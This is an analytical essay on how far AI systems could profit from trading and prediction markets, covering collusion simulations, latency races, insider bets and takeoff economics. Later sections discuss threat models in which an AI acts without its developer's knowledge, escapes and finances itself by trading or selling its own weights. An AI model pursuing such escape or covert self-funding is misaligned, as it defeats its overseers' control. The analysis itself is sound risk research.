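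This gives traders a reason to differ from their rivals. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 model in which a player can do better by choosing a different language model from its competitors than by choosing the most accurate one. Such a choice is often possible because many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, according to earlier research reviewed in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026).

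Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how similar different AIs' real trades are. Forecasts and exam answers are an imperfect substitute, because two systems with the same forecasts can choose different markets and stake different amounts. A direct test would be to give systems built on different models the same amount of money and access to the same markets, then compare their positions.

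### False signals from cheap analysis

Simonian argues that AI could create new pricing mistakes as well as remove old ones. In Grossman and Stiglitz's theory, some mispricing has to remain so that traders can earn enough from it to pay for their research. Simonian thinks that as AI makes searching for patterns almost free, the main cost of research becomes checking whether the patterns are real.

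A trader might use AI to test 10,000 possible signals for predicting share prices. If none works, about 500 will still pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by chance. If 100 do work and 80 of those pass, about 495 of the other 9,900 will pass too, so about 86% of the apparent discoveries will be false. Traders who run similar searches on the same data will find many of the same false patterns. When they all buy shares based on the same pattern, they push the price up, which makes the pattern seem to work and attracts more buyers.

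Simonian's Algorithmic Market Hypothesis is that prices reflect "the dominant algorithmic interpretation of information". That interpretation can be wrong, and different kinds of AI can produce different interpretations. For example, a model that analyzes earnings calls may value a share differently from one that analyzes past prices. If the gap is larger than the cost of trading, someone can profit from it.

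Checking a signal is especially hard when it comes from a language model that its developer keeps changing. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years of results before its average return is two standard errors above zero. If the developer replaces the model after six months, the average return will be only about 0.7 standard errors above zero. A firm can avoid this by keeping an old version, but it then misses improvements.

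A better AI could profit by recognising false signals. Suppose a false signal leads other AIs to push a share worth $100 up to $104. An AI that bets against the share makes $4 if the price returns to $100. But if the others first push the price to $110, the AI is down $6 and may have to close the bet at a loss if it has borrowed too much. It needs to predict when the other AIs will stop buying, as well as what the share is worth. Simonian imagines systems that specialise in this, for example by learning that a particular rival is overconfident about biotechnology companies. Prices could then drift away from the companies' real prospects, but only so far, because the reward for betting against an error grows with the error and the companies' profits eventually become known.

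This account is plausible, but Simonian supports it with illustrative simulations instead of market data. Traders also have good reason to avoid false signals, since trading on them loses money. A careful researcher would not use a 5% threshold for 10,000 tests, and a more capable AI presumably wouldn't either. A strong AI may profit from weak ones for a while, but nobody knows how much, or how quickly the weak ones would improve or run out of money.

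### Learning not to compete

AIs might also keep their profits high by competing less with each other. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which a few AIs know exactly what an asset is worth. They trade against noise traders and investors who ignore news, and who instead buy when the price is below its usual level and sell when it is above. A market maker sets the price.

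The AIs' own orders move the price against them, so they would earn more in total if they all placed smaller orders. The model's formulas give two fully competitive AIs a profit of about 49 each per period. If both traded only as much as a single owner of both would want, they would earn 55 each. But if only one did, the other could earn 62 by trading more, leaving the first with 41. Each AI therefore has an incentive to trade heavily, even though both earn less when both do.

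The simulated AIs nevertheless earned about 54 each. They used a form of reinforcement learning called Q-learning, which keeps a table of each order size's estimated profitability in each situation. Each situation was defined by the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. The AIs could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

When there was little noise trading, the AIs learned to punish heavy trading. A large price movement meant that someone had probably placed a large order. After such a movement, both AIs traded heavily for about two periods, which lowered both their profits, and then went back to small orders. An AI that tried to take more than its share gained for one period and lost afterwards. When the researchers hid the previous price from the AIs, the extra profit disappeared, which is strong evidence that it depended on this punishment.

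When there was a lot of noise, each AI could infer little from the price about what the other had done, and neither punished the other. They limited their orders because of a learning error that the researchers call "artificial stupidity". Suppose an AI places a large buy order just as noise traders are also buying. The price jumps and the AI loses money, so it rates large orders as bad and rarely tries them again, which leaves the estimate too low. If the noise traders had been selling instead, the AI would have overestimated the value of large orders, but it would have kept placing them and corrected the estimate. Because only the underestimates last, the AIs end up too cautious, which raises their combined profit.

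The simulated AIs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on their strategies, which in real trading, at one period per second, would take between about eight months and 1,600 years. Firms can train algorithms in simulated markets, but the cooperation would carry over only if their real rivals behaved like the simulated ones. The extra profit from cooperating was also only about 10%, and for two AIs it can't exceed 12.5%. With nine AIs, perfect cooperation would nearly triple each one's profit, from about 4.4 to 12.2, but the simulated AIs achieved a smaller share of the possible gain as their number grew.

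Smarter AIs might cooperate less, because an AI that understood why it had lost money would not give up on large orders after one piece of bad luck. An earlier version of the study found that algorithms that forgot past results more slowly, and so learned more accurately, earned less extra profit in noisy markets. But smarter AIs might instead cooperate more. Goldstein describes newer simulations in which AIs that plan ahead learned to buy together, create a price bubble and then sell together.

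In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because the AIs have no agreement and no intent. This matters legally, since courts usually look for evidence of both, but it doesn't change the AIs' profits or what investors lose to them.

### How much depends on the lead

In the same simulated market, an AI earns much more when it is far ahead of other traders than when it has equals. An AI that knows the asset's value and has no informed rivals earns 110 per period. If ten AIs know the value and compete fully, each earns only 3.6.

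The formulas extend to a leader with weaker rivals. Suppose there are n AIs in total. All of them can predict a share k of the variation in the asset's value, and the leader alone can predict the rest. If the AIs compete fully and price impact stays the same, the leader's expected profit is

440 × [k/(n + 1)² + (1 − k)/4],

where 440 comes from the simulation's settings. Each of the other AIs earns 440k/(n + 1)².

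| AIs in the market | Profit of the best AI | Profit of each other AI |
|---|---|---|
| One that can predict everything | 110 | none present |
| One that can predict half of the variation | 55 | none present |
| Two that can predict everything | 49 | 49 |
| Ten that can predict everything | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| A leader that can predict everything and nine that can predict half | 57 | 1.8 |
| A leader that can predict everything and nine that can predict 90% | 14 | 3.3 |

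An AI that can predict only half of the variation, but has no rivals, earns about 15 times as much as each of ten AIs that can predict all of it. A leader whose own accuracy stays the same loses three quarters of its profit when its nine rivals improve from predicting half of the variation to predicting 90%, because almost all of its profit comes from what only it can predict. The calculation assumes that the weaker AIs fail to predict some of the variation but never trade on false signals. If they did, the leader could earn more than the table shows, for as long as they kept doing so.

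A lead also gives rivals a reason to catch up. In the earlier version of the collusion study, the researchers let the simulated AIs choose how advanced their own learning algorithms would be. One AI could gain by upgrading alone, but if all of them upgraded, they would all earn less, and they often settled on less advanced algorithms. Real firms are unlikely to hold back this way, because they can't easily see which models their rivals use, and AI developers want to sell their best models to everybody.

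## Advantages other than better prediction

An AI that predicts no better than its rivals could still make money in these markets. It might react to news sooner, learn a fact nobody else knows, or bet on something it can influence. It might also start a company instead of trading. Greater intelligence helps much more with some of these than with others.

### Speed

Suppose the price of an S&P 500 futures contract jumps in Chicago. Funds that track the same index are worth more too, but for an instant some traders are still offering to sell them at the old price. Whoever reaches the exchange first can buy at that price, unless the sellers cancel their offers in time. Economists call this latency arbitrage. It takes almost no forecasting skill, because every competing firm sees the same price change and knows what it means. Somebody profits even if all the firms are equally fast, because exchanges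 process orders one at a time.

Ordinary market data show who won these races but not who lost, so the races are hard to count. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, counted them using every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. The average share in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often led by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the average race was worth about £2. Six firms won 82% of the races.

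Aquilina and colleagues estimate that these small prizes add up to about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Their estimates range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together orders must arrive to count as a race. They extrapolate from one exchange and leave out futures, bonds, currencies and options. The firms' profit is smaller than the total prize because they spend heavily on faster equipment. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the competition for speed as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm has to pay for speed because the others do.

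Large language models are far too slow to compete directly with the fastest trading systems. According to *Exstill* (2026), the record time from receiving market data to sending an order is 13.9 billionths of a second. In a simulated trading test, a language model with 14 billion parameters took between 0.71 and 1.30 seconds per decision, so even its fastest decisions took about 50 million times as long. Smaller models are faster but make worse decisions. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) found that moderate cuts in delay raised a model's simulated trading returns, but returns fell once further cuts made the model too inaccurate.

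A model can design a system that runs much faster than the model itself. The fastest trading firms put their trading rules on chips that engineers can reconfigure for a particular task. In *LAAFD* (2026), language-model agents converted 15 ordinary programs into code for such chips. The code achieved 99.9% of the performance of experts' hand-tuned code and cost about $50 to produce, not counting servers. These were scientific programs rather than trading systems, and matching experts would not be enough to beat the leading trading firms. But a lead of a few millionths of a second wins a race to trade, so a slightly better design could be worth a lot until rivals caught up.

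The profit available from these races would not grow with the AI's intelligence, though. On the central estimate, an AI that won every race would earn about $5 billion a year from trading shares, before costs. Exchanges could also eliminate this profit by collecting orders for a brief interval and matching them together, so that arriving slightly earlier no longer mattered. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%.

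Language models have a better chance where prices take seconds or minutes to adjust and the news needs interpreting. Kiplinger's *Why You Should Avoid Prediction Markets* gives the example of a bettor who learns early that a star quarterback has a concussion. An AI that reads an injury report in one second and understands what it means for the game could bet before most people finish reading it.

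### Inside information

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes six new Polymarket accounts that made about $1.2 million by betting on an American strike by that date. One of them made about $553,000 and placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when prices implied a 17% chance of a strike.

Suppose a superhuman forecaster had studied all the public evidence at that moment and correctly judged the chance to be 30%. It would have had a 13-cent edge on a 17-cent contract. Under Kelly's rule, it would have staked about 16% of its capital and grown that capital by about 5% on average per bet of this kind. Someone who knew the strike was coming could have staked everything and multiplied their money by almost six.

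More intelligence would not close this gap unless the public evidence revealed more, which governments try to prevent. Timing is especially hard to infer. A forecaster may be able to tell that an attack is likely this year but not which day it will happen. According to *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a certain date.

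Trading records alone can't prove that the owners of the six accounts had inside information. Other cases have more direct evidence. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged an Army master sergeant with using classified information to bet on the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. According to Quartz (2026), they allege that he helped plan the operation and made about $410,000. In May, prosecutors charged a Google engineer with betting on the company's unpublished search rankings. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) reports that he allegedly traded 23 contracts with nearly perfect accuracy and made about $1.2 million.

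Insiders nevertheless seem to take only a small part of the winnings. According to a summary by Macey and Enriques, Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues studied 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and identified 967 as likely insiders. Those accounts had made 1.3% of the profits. About 3% of all accounts were persistently skilled. They traded in 78 markets on average and seemed to win by analysing public information better or faster, or by exploiting inconsistent prices and other bettors' biases. The study doesn't establish how many of these skilled traders are AI systems.

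The 1.3% may be too low, because a test that looks for implausibly good records can miss someone who knows one secret and bets once. Mitts and Ofir searched more broadly and found suspicious bets that made $143 million in total over two years. They first called this almost certainly a lower bound on anomalous profit, but according to Macey and Enriques, the paper's August revision no longer presents it as a measure of insiders' profits. The suspicious bets won 75.0% of the time, close to the 74.4% implied by their prices, so most of these bettors probably had no special information. But the most suspicious bets did much better than their prices implied.

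In *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, Landymore (2026) reports that the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group, found 152 accounts whose long-shot bets on military events won 97.2% of the time. The group counted only bets with an implied chance of 35% or less, so ordinary bettors would have won at most about a third of them. But if the group chose the accounts partly because they had won, the win rate is much less informative.

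An AI could gain some of an insider's advantage by noticing and copying the insider's trades. After one of these accounts bet on US military action in Iran, two other bettors copied it, one with $200,000 and the other with $100,000. An AI that watched every account might spot such bets sooner than people do. But it would still pay a higher price than the insider did, and it would sometimes copy someone who was only guessing.

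AI systems that work for many companies might also see more confidential information than any employee does. Trading on it could be a crime. The law firm Debevoise, in *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026), notes that the legal theories behind the soldier's case could also apply to company secrets. Polymarket has referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department (Tupikova, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, 2026).

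### Discovering new facts

American law does not require traders to have equal information. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates prediction markets in the United States, prohibits trading that involves deception or breaches a duty to keep information confidential. When it adopted this rule in 2011, it said people could generally trade on information they had obtained lawfully. Macey and Enriques think the rule should continue to allow trading by a meteorologist with a better model, or by a researcher who lawfully discovers facts before others do.

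The 2021 essay *Can You Beat the Market?* explains that oil companies often buy drilling rights around a site before they drill a test well. If the well finds oil, those rights become more valuable. Better analysis of existing maps might improve a company's choice of site, but someone still has to pay to drill to find out what is underground, and many wells are dry. The essay also argues that three or four well-informed competitors can be enough to bid away most of the profit.

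An AI could do some kinds of research on a scale that people can't afford. Suppose an analyst would charge $5,000 to interview a company's suppliers, and the findings would be worth $2,000 in trading profit. Nobody would pay for the interviews. An AI that could do the same work for $100 would make $1,900 per company, or $7.6 million from 4,000 companies if the findings were equally valuable. The interviews would also give it private knowledge, which AIs lack when they learn only from prices. The profit would last only until rivals could do the same interviews with a similar AI.

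Other research would speed up much less. An AI could choose better places to drill or better drugs to test, but the drilling and the trials would still take time and money. Intelligence is therefore most profitable where facts are scattered and tedious to collect, because the main cost there is labour.

### Influence over outcomes

Some contracts depend on events that a trader can affect, so that trader doesn't need to forecast anything. A member of a losing sports team might profit from the defeat, and a politician can decide whether to attend an event that other people are betting on. In July 2026, the CFTC found that George Santos, a former member of Congress, had traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address while misleading the public about his plans. Macey and Enriques report that the CFTC ordered him to give up about $17,600, pay a penalty of $17,500 and stop trading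 for three years.

Macey and Enriques call these "corruption-prone event contracts" and compare them to life insurance that a stranger takes out on someone else, which gives the stranger a reason to want that person dead. A British law of 1774 therefore voided such policies rather than waiting to punish any harm. Macey and Enriques likewise want regulators to bar exchanges from listing most contracts whose outcome one person or a small group can control, with exceptions for contracts that have a clear use, such as protecting businesses against changes in interest rates. Other legal scholars prefer to allow more contracts and punish manipulation aggressively afterward.

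Prediction market rules already restrict some contracts and some bettors. US exchanges may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, and the CFTC can block contracts on subjects such as war, terrorism and assassination if they are against the public interest. In early 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket barred candidates from betting on their own races, athletes on their own leagues, and employees on contracts tied to their employers.

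For people, this kind of advantage usually comes from holding a particular position, and cleverness adds little. A very capable AI might be different, because it could influence events that no single person controls. Contracts that are safe among human traders could then become unsafe, and rules that exclude particular groups of people might not be enough. Contracts on the weather or a large economy's unemployment rate would still be harder to influence than those on one person's decisions.

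Moving a price without changing the outcome is much less promising. A trader who pushes a contract above its true value has to overpay for it, and better-informed traders profit by selling. Macey and Enriques cite historical and experimental evidence that attempts to distort political betting markets have usually had only brief effects.

### Building companies instead of trading

Prediction-market traders can win only what other traders lose, but a company can make money while its customers also gain. If a product costs $40 to make and is worth $100 to a customer, a price of $70 leaves the company and the customer each $30 better off. The customer then has a reason to come back and to recommend the product, whereas a trader who keeps losing to an AI has a reason to stop trading. A highly capable AI might therefore earn far more by inventing products than by trading.

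Figures from the prediction-market business suggest that owning a popular exchange can be worth much more than winning the bets on it. Macey and Enriques put the value of all outstanding contracts on the US platforms of Kalshi and Polymarket at less than $500 million, and they cite an August 2026 report that Kalshi was aiming for a valuation of $40 billion. The two figures are not directly comparable, because new contracts constantly replace old ones and a valuation reflects hopes about many years of profits.

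The stock market is far larger, but even Renaissance's Medallion fund has earned only about $3 billion a year there. *Can You Beat the Market?* contrasts Renaissance with the investor Warren Buffett, who said that his company, Berkshire Hathaway, would be lucky to be worth half as much if it had not bought its first insurance business. The example only partly fits, since the insurance business also gave Buffett cheap money to buy shares. Still, much of his success came from owning businesses, not just from timing trades in shares.

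A company can take years to develop a product, win customers and get regulators' approval, while a trader can make money within days and needs no customers. A trader with an edge might also multiply a small sum quickly, as the founder of Preseen says he did, but could not keep doing so as the sum grew. An AI might therefore trade to raise its first few million dollars and then invest them in a business with more room to grow.

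Companies also face rivals who adapt. If several companies have AIs that can design equally good products, they will copy each other and cut prices, so a company's profit also depends on how far ahead of its rivals it is. If competition forces the price of the $70 product down to $45, the company's gain falls from $30 to $5, but the customer's rises to $55. Each sale still creates $60 of value, so AI developers and their customers have a reason to keep expanding production long after a trading strategy would have run out of people to profit from.

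## What trading profits mean for takeoff and concentrated power

Some stories about AI gaining power start with trading. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes a hypothetical company that trains an AI with roughly human abilities, then uses the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it. The copies could make money, partly by quantitative trading, and use it to rent hardware for more copies. If trading could pay for this, takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it) could be fast, and whoever controlled the AI would not need investors or customers.

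### A return of 2% a day

People who expect AI to trade very well sometimes suggest that it could make 2% a day. Over the 252 trading days in a year, that would multiply its money by 1.02²⁵², or about 147. At that rate, $1 million would grow to about $147 million after one year, about $22 billion after two and more than $3 trillion after three.

Rapid growth from trading is much easier to believe in the first year than in the third. If a trader follows Kelly's rule and finds one 50-cent contract a day that is really worth 60 cents, their capital grows by about 2% a day before costs. The founder of Preseen says his money grew faster than that for seven months. But to keep growing at that 2% rate, a trader has to place bets 147 times as large each year, and their own orders increasingly move prices against them.

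The earnings of today's most successful traders suggest roughly where the growth would stop. Jane Street, a trading firm with 3,500 employees, took in $39.6 billion of trading revenue in 2025, a Wall Street record, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026) puts the revenue of all non-bank trading firms at $114 billion and banks' trading revenue at $260.7 billion. Hedge funds made a record $543 billion for their investors in 2025, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Top 20 Hedge Funds Earn $115B In 2025*.

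Another approach is to estimate how much investors are willing to lose. *Presidential Address* (French, 2008) compares what investors in American shares paid in fund fees, trading costs and other expenses with what they would have paid if everyone had simply held the whole market. The difference, the cost of trying to beat the market, averaged 0.67% of the market's value a year from 1980 to 2006. American listed companies were worth $78.7 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Research Quarterly*, published by SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade association. At French's rate, investors would now be spending about $527 billion a year.

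| Benchmark | Amount per year | Capital that would earn as much at 2% a day | Trading days to reach it from $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medallion fund, average | $3.2 billion | $0.6 billion | 326 |
| Jane Street, 2025 | $39.6 billion | $7.9 billion | 453 |
| All non-bank trading firms, 2025 | $114 billion | $23 billion | 506 |
| Banks' trading, 2025 | $260.7 billion | $52 billion | 548 |
| Cost of trying to beat the US market, at French's rate | $527 billion | $105 billion | 584 |
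| All hedge funds, 2025 | $543 billion | $108 billion | 585 |

After about two years and four months, the AI would be making money faster than all the world's hedge funds combined did in their best year. In its third year it would have to make more than $3 trillion, nearly six times as much as they made in that best year.

### How much of that money a better trader could win

Most of the amounts in the table are not rewards for predicting prices well. Hedge funds made $543 billion in 2025, while their capital grew by $640 billion to about $5.15 trillion, according to HFR's *Global Hedge Fund Industry Capital Surges Past Historic $5 Trillion Milestone* (2026). That is a return of about 11% on their average capital. Cash earned roughly 4%, and the S&P 500 rose 16.4%, according to SIFMA (2026). If the funds' average beta was 0.4, cash returns and exposure to the market would account for all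 but about $110 billion of the $543 billion. With a beta of 0.6, they would account for all of it.

Jane Street's revenue also includes gains on long-term investments. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) reports that the firm invested early in the AI companies Anthropic and CoreWeave. Part of its revenue therefore came from the rise in those companies' value. In July 2026 it lost about $15 billion, partly through its stake in an AI-focused hedge fund.

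The total can still grow. Despite the July loss, Jane Street had taken in more than $40 billion in 2026 by mid-August. Its rival Citadel Securities had trading revenue of about $12.2 billion in all of 2025, according to Sen (2026), and $7.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue*. Its net income for that quarter was $3.3 billion, or 45% of revenue. Prices were unusually volatile, which helps these firms, so their revenue and profits may not stay this high.

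French's total is mostly fees, and an AI could collect those only by persuading people to let it manage their money. It also leaves out what investors lose to each other, which is what a better trader would win. But the total does help show how much investors will tolerate losing. It stayed between 0.61% and 0.74% of the market's value in 24 of the 27 years, so they seem willing to lose about that much for decades. The share may be lower today, because fund fees were already falling and institutions were moving money into passive funds.

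Today's profits don't strictly limit what a superhuman AI could make, because they reflect the mistakes that today's traders can find, and the AI might find many more. The world's stock markets were worth $157.8 trillion in 2025, so an AI that won 1% of their value each year would make almost $1.6 trillion. But investors losing that much could protect themselves by buying an index fund and rarely trading. An AI that made tens of billions of dollars a year would only match existing firms. To make hundreds of billions, it would have to displace most of them or find a large new source of mistakes, and to make trillions, it would need investors to keep trading while losing far more than they ever have.

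Running more copies of an AI would not increase trading profits much. If 300 million copies shared all the revenue of the non-bank trading firms, each would take in $380 a year, whereas Jane Street took in about $11 million per employee. Cold Takes mentions trading as only one of several ways for the copies to make money, and most copies would have to do something else.

### Whether profits buy more intelligence

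The speed of takeoff depends less on how much an AI earns from trading than on what it buys with the money. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls the key quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use its abilities to get more or faster computers or better algorithms, become more capable as a result, and repeat the process. The returns are high if each improvement leads to another at least as large.

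Yudkowsky illustrates this with the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reaction dies out if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1, and grows if k is above 1. Yudkowsky describes three corresponding futures for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", each improvement leads to a smaller one and progress stalls. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1 and AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. In an "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1 and a single AI could improve itself very quickly.

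The same reasoning applies to a firm that spends all its trading profits on improving its AI. Suppose rivals catch up within a year, so the firm has to pay for its lead again every year, and that spending ten times as much would increase its edge by 30%. Under the square-root law of price impact, profit grows with the cube of the edge.

If an investor then paid for one year of tenfold spending, the firm's profit would rise to 1.3³, or about 2.2, times its old level. If the firm spent that profit, the next year's would be only about 1.3 times the old level, and the firm would soon be back where it started. Growth would sustain itself only if tenfold spending multiplied the edge by more than 2.15, the cube root of ten. Even then it could not continue for long, because a 4-cent edge on a 50-cent contract can grow by that factor only three times before the next increase would take it past 50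 cents, the most such a contract can be mispriced.

Trading is therefore more likely to give an AI a single boost than to drive an intelligence explosion. But an AI could also improve its own software without earning money first. If the returns on such improvements were high, takeoff could be fast even without trading profits.

Delays also affect how fast growth happens. In Fermi's reactor, k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because some neutrons took a while to appear. If they had all appeared at once, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. A trader can spend a few million dollars on rented computers immediately, but one who wants to spend $50 billion may have to wait for factories to make the chips and builders to finish the data centres.

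### Trading profits and AI budgets

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. An AI that had taken all the revenue of the non-bank trading firms could have paid for a little over a quarter of that spending. If it had kept 45% of the revenue as profit, as Citadel Securities did in its record quarter, it could have paid for about an eighth.

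Trading profits would matter more to a single company. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was reportedly about $13 billion, a third of Jane Street's, although AI companies' sales have grown quickly since. But a leading AI company can raise money from investors, who will pay for years of losses if they expect large profits later. Trading would be most valuable to a group or system that can't tell investors what the money is for, such as a secret government project or an AI acting without its developer's knowledge.

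In one case, trading helped pay for advanced AI. High-Flyer, a Chinese quantitative hedge fund, had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia chips before its founder, Liang Wenfeng, started the AI company DeepSeek in 2023. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, which soon produced models that competed with those of much richer American companies. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research or the purchase of the chips.

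High-Flyer's funding of DeepSeek shows that a successful hedge fund could pay for its own AI research, at least when training a competitive model was relatively cheap. But people ran the fund, so the case does not show that an AI can finance itself. The process would be self-reinforcing only if DeepSeek's models also increased High-Flyer's trading profits. DeepSeek published the weights of its main models, so any trading advantage they offered was also available to High-Flyer's rivals.

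### What a copied strategy is worth

An AI that escaped from its developer would start with little money, but it might have something valuable to sell. In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu and Shulman (2021) compare the AI to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. The fund is 10,000 times richer, so even if the employee's money doubled every year relative to the fund's, catching up would take about 13 years. If the employee earned 10% a year and the fund earned 5%, it would take almost 200 years.

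But the employee also knows the fund's trading strategies and could sell them to a competitor. Xu and Shulman suggest this knowledge might be worth closer to 10% of the fund than to the 0.01% the employee has in cash. The Medallion fund supports the idea that strategies can be worth more than capital. Many investors could have supplied its capital of perhaps $5 billion, but hardly anyone else knew how to earn $3.2 billion a year with it.

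A strategy loses value when more people use it, though. In the simulated market described earlier, one informed trader earned 110 per period, while two earned 49 each. Someone who bought a stolen strategy could therefore gain 49 per period, and its original owner would lose 61. The thief would do best to sell to one rich buyer and convince them that nobody else would get a copy.

Xu and Shulman apply the same reasoning to the AI's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior and that anyone with enough computers could use to run it. They suppose that the AI cost $1 trillion to train and estimate that a competitor would pay between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion for a copy. The upper figure seems too high, because their own assumptions imply a maximum of $750 billion. They assume that a monopoly on the AI is worth up to $3 trillion, competition halves the available profit, and the buyer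 gets at most half of what remains. One reader objected that competition between two sellers can cut profits by much more than half, since each can keep undercutting the other.

The analogy probably understates the AI's position in one respect. A stolen trading strategy is useful only for trading, but a general AI can also write software or design products, so its weights could be very valuable to a buyer who doesn't trade.

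### What a forecasting limit implies about AI in general

Narayanan and Kapoor treat forecasting and persuasion as tests of their wider view that AI will rarely surpass people by as much as it has in chess. If AI levels off near the best human forecasters, they would expect it to level off on many other important tasks too.

That inference works only if AI stops improving at forecasting because little predictable information is left, rather than because of a fixable weakness in the models. Forecasting would also have to resemble the other tasks that give people wealth and power. An AI that can't predict next year's election might still design a better battery, because the battery's chemistry doesn't change in response to the design and engineers can test it as often as they like.

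In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves compares Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to saying that superintelligence is unlikely to be a big deal because AI will never beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. He regards forecasting as an exception and considers chess, mathematics and programming better guides to what is coming. In July 2026 he wrote that AI was already passing the best humans in much of mathematics and coding. He does tentatively accept persuasion as a meaningful test.

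Reeves's view also assumes that an AI can accomplish a lot in the world without forecasting it much better than people do. This is clearly true of proving a theorem, but less clearly true of running a country or winning a war, where plans depend on how other people will react. Still, a capable planner can often avoid difficult forecasts. A company that can't predict which of five products will sell can make all five cheaply and keep the one that does. A planner who reacts quickly also doesn't need to forecast as far ahead.

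A plateau in forecasting would therefore be only weak evidence about which side is right. Suppose someone considers the two views equally likely, and thinks a plateau has a 90% chance if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about AI in general and a 70% chance if Reeves is. Seeing a plateau would raise their confidence in Narayanan and Kapoor only from 50% to 56%. If AI instead went far beyond the best human forecasters, that confidence would fall to 25%. Progress in science, engineering and business would be a more direct test, since the two sides expect different results there.

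### Better decisions

A forecast can be worth much more to someone making a decision than to a trader. Suppose a company has 100 possible projects, each equally likely to gain or lose $10 million. Without better information, the company can expect to break even. But suppose a forecaster can divide them into 50 projects with a 54% chance of success and 50 with a 46% chance. If the company carries out only the better 50, each has an expected gain of $0.8 million, for a total of $40 million.

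A trader with the same four-point advantage would lose it if everyone else bought the forecaster, because the price of a 50-cent contract would move to 54 or 46 cents. The company would still gain $40 million, unless its rivals used the forecaster to choose competing projects.

Even a tiny improvement in accuracy can matter when the stakes are high. Suppose a government receives 100 warnings of attack, of which five are real. An attack does $10 billion of damage, and going on alert costs $1 billion but prevents the damage. If the government can't tell the warnings apart, each has a 5% chance of being real, so going on alert costs more than it saves on average. The government therefore ignores the warnings, and the five attacks do $50 billion of damage.

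A better forecaster might give 20 of the warnings a 20% chance and the other 80 a chance of 1.25%. Four of the attacks would be in the first group and one in the second. The government would spend $20 billion on 20 alerts and suffer one attack, for a total cost of $30 billion. This would save $20 billion, though the Brier score would improve by less than 0.006. Reliably detecting an improvement that small would take a forecasting test with thousands of questions. A trader with the same forecasts could win only what other people had bet on the attacks.

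War and diplomacy are also adversarial, but they have no public price that quickly comes to reflect what the best forecaster knows. A government that could judge more accurately how much a rival would give up before fighting might win concessions for years before the rival understood why. The rival could respond by behaving less predictably or by getting a similar forecaster. If both governments had one, some of their gains would cancel out, but both might benefit from seeing that a compromise would leave them better off than a war.

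### Private and public forecasters

How a better forecaster affects the balance of power depends partly on who can use it. If its developer keeps it private, the developer can trade on its forecasts and make better decisions than anyone else. If the developer sells it widely, prices soon reflect its forecasts and the trading profits disappear, but companies and governments can still use it to make better decisions.

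Market competition gives a developer some reason to sell. A trading advantage lasts only until rivals build something similar, which may take about six months if Alexander is right, while a subscription business can keep earning money after that. But a developer could also sell a good version and keep a better one. If the public version predicted half of what the private one did, buyers would still lose to the developer, though less than they would without it.

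A forecaster that everyone relies on would also give its owner influence. The owner could bias the forecasts on a few questions it cared about, such as whether a proposed law would harm the economy. Users could catch consistent bias on questions that come up often by comparing forecasts with outcomes, but bias on rare events would be much harder to catch because there are few outcomes to compare. Access to several independent forecasters would help, provided they did not all run on the same model.

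### Who could use a lead

To make billions, a trader with a good model also needs capital, fast connections to exchanges, data and willing lenders. Large trading firms already have all four. Jane Street was preparing to issue $14.6 billion of bonds the week news of its July loss came out, and large investors bought them. If an AI company sold the same improved model to everyone, a firm like this could probably make far more from it than a newcomer could. AI companies, however, can use a new model before anyone else. A partnership between a trading firm and an AI company could combine these strengths, as High-Flyer and DeepSeek partly did within one group.

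The events of July 2026 show how much capital matters even to people who understand AI well. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the hedge fund Situational Awareness to bet on the growth of AI. According to the Chinese financial news report *“AI股神”爆仓拖累*, from Wallstreetcn, the fund had very high returns in the first half of the year, partly on borrowed money. Then AI-related shares fell sharply, and some chip companies lost about half their value. The lenders demanded more collateral, and the fund sold most of its public shares to Ken Griffin's firm Citadel.

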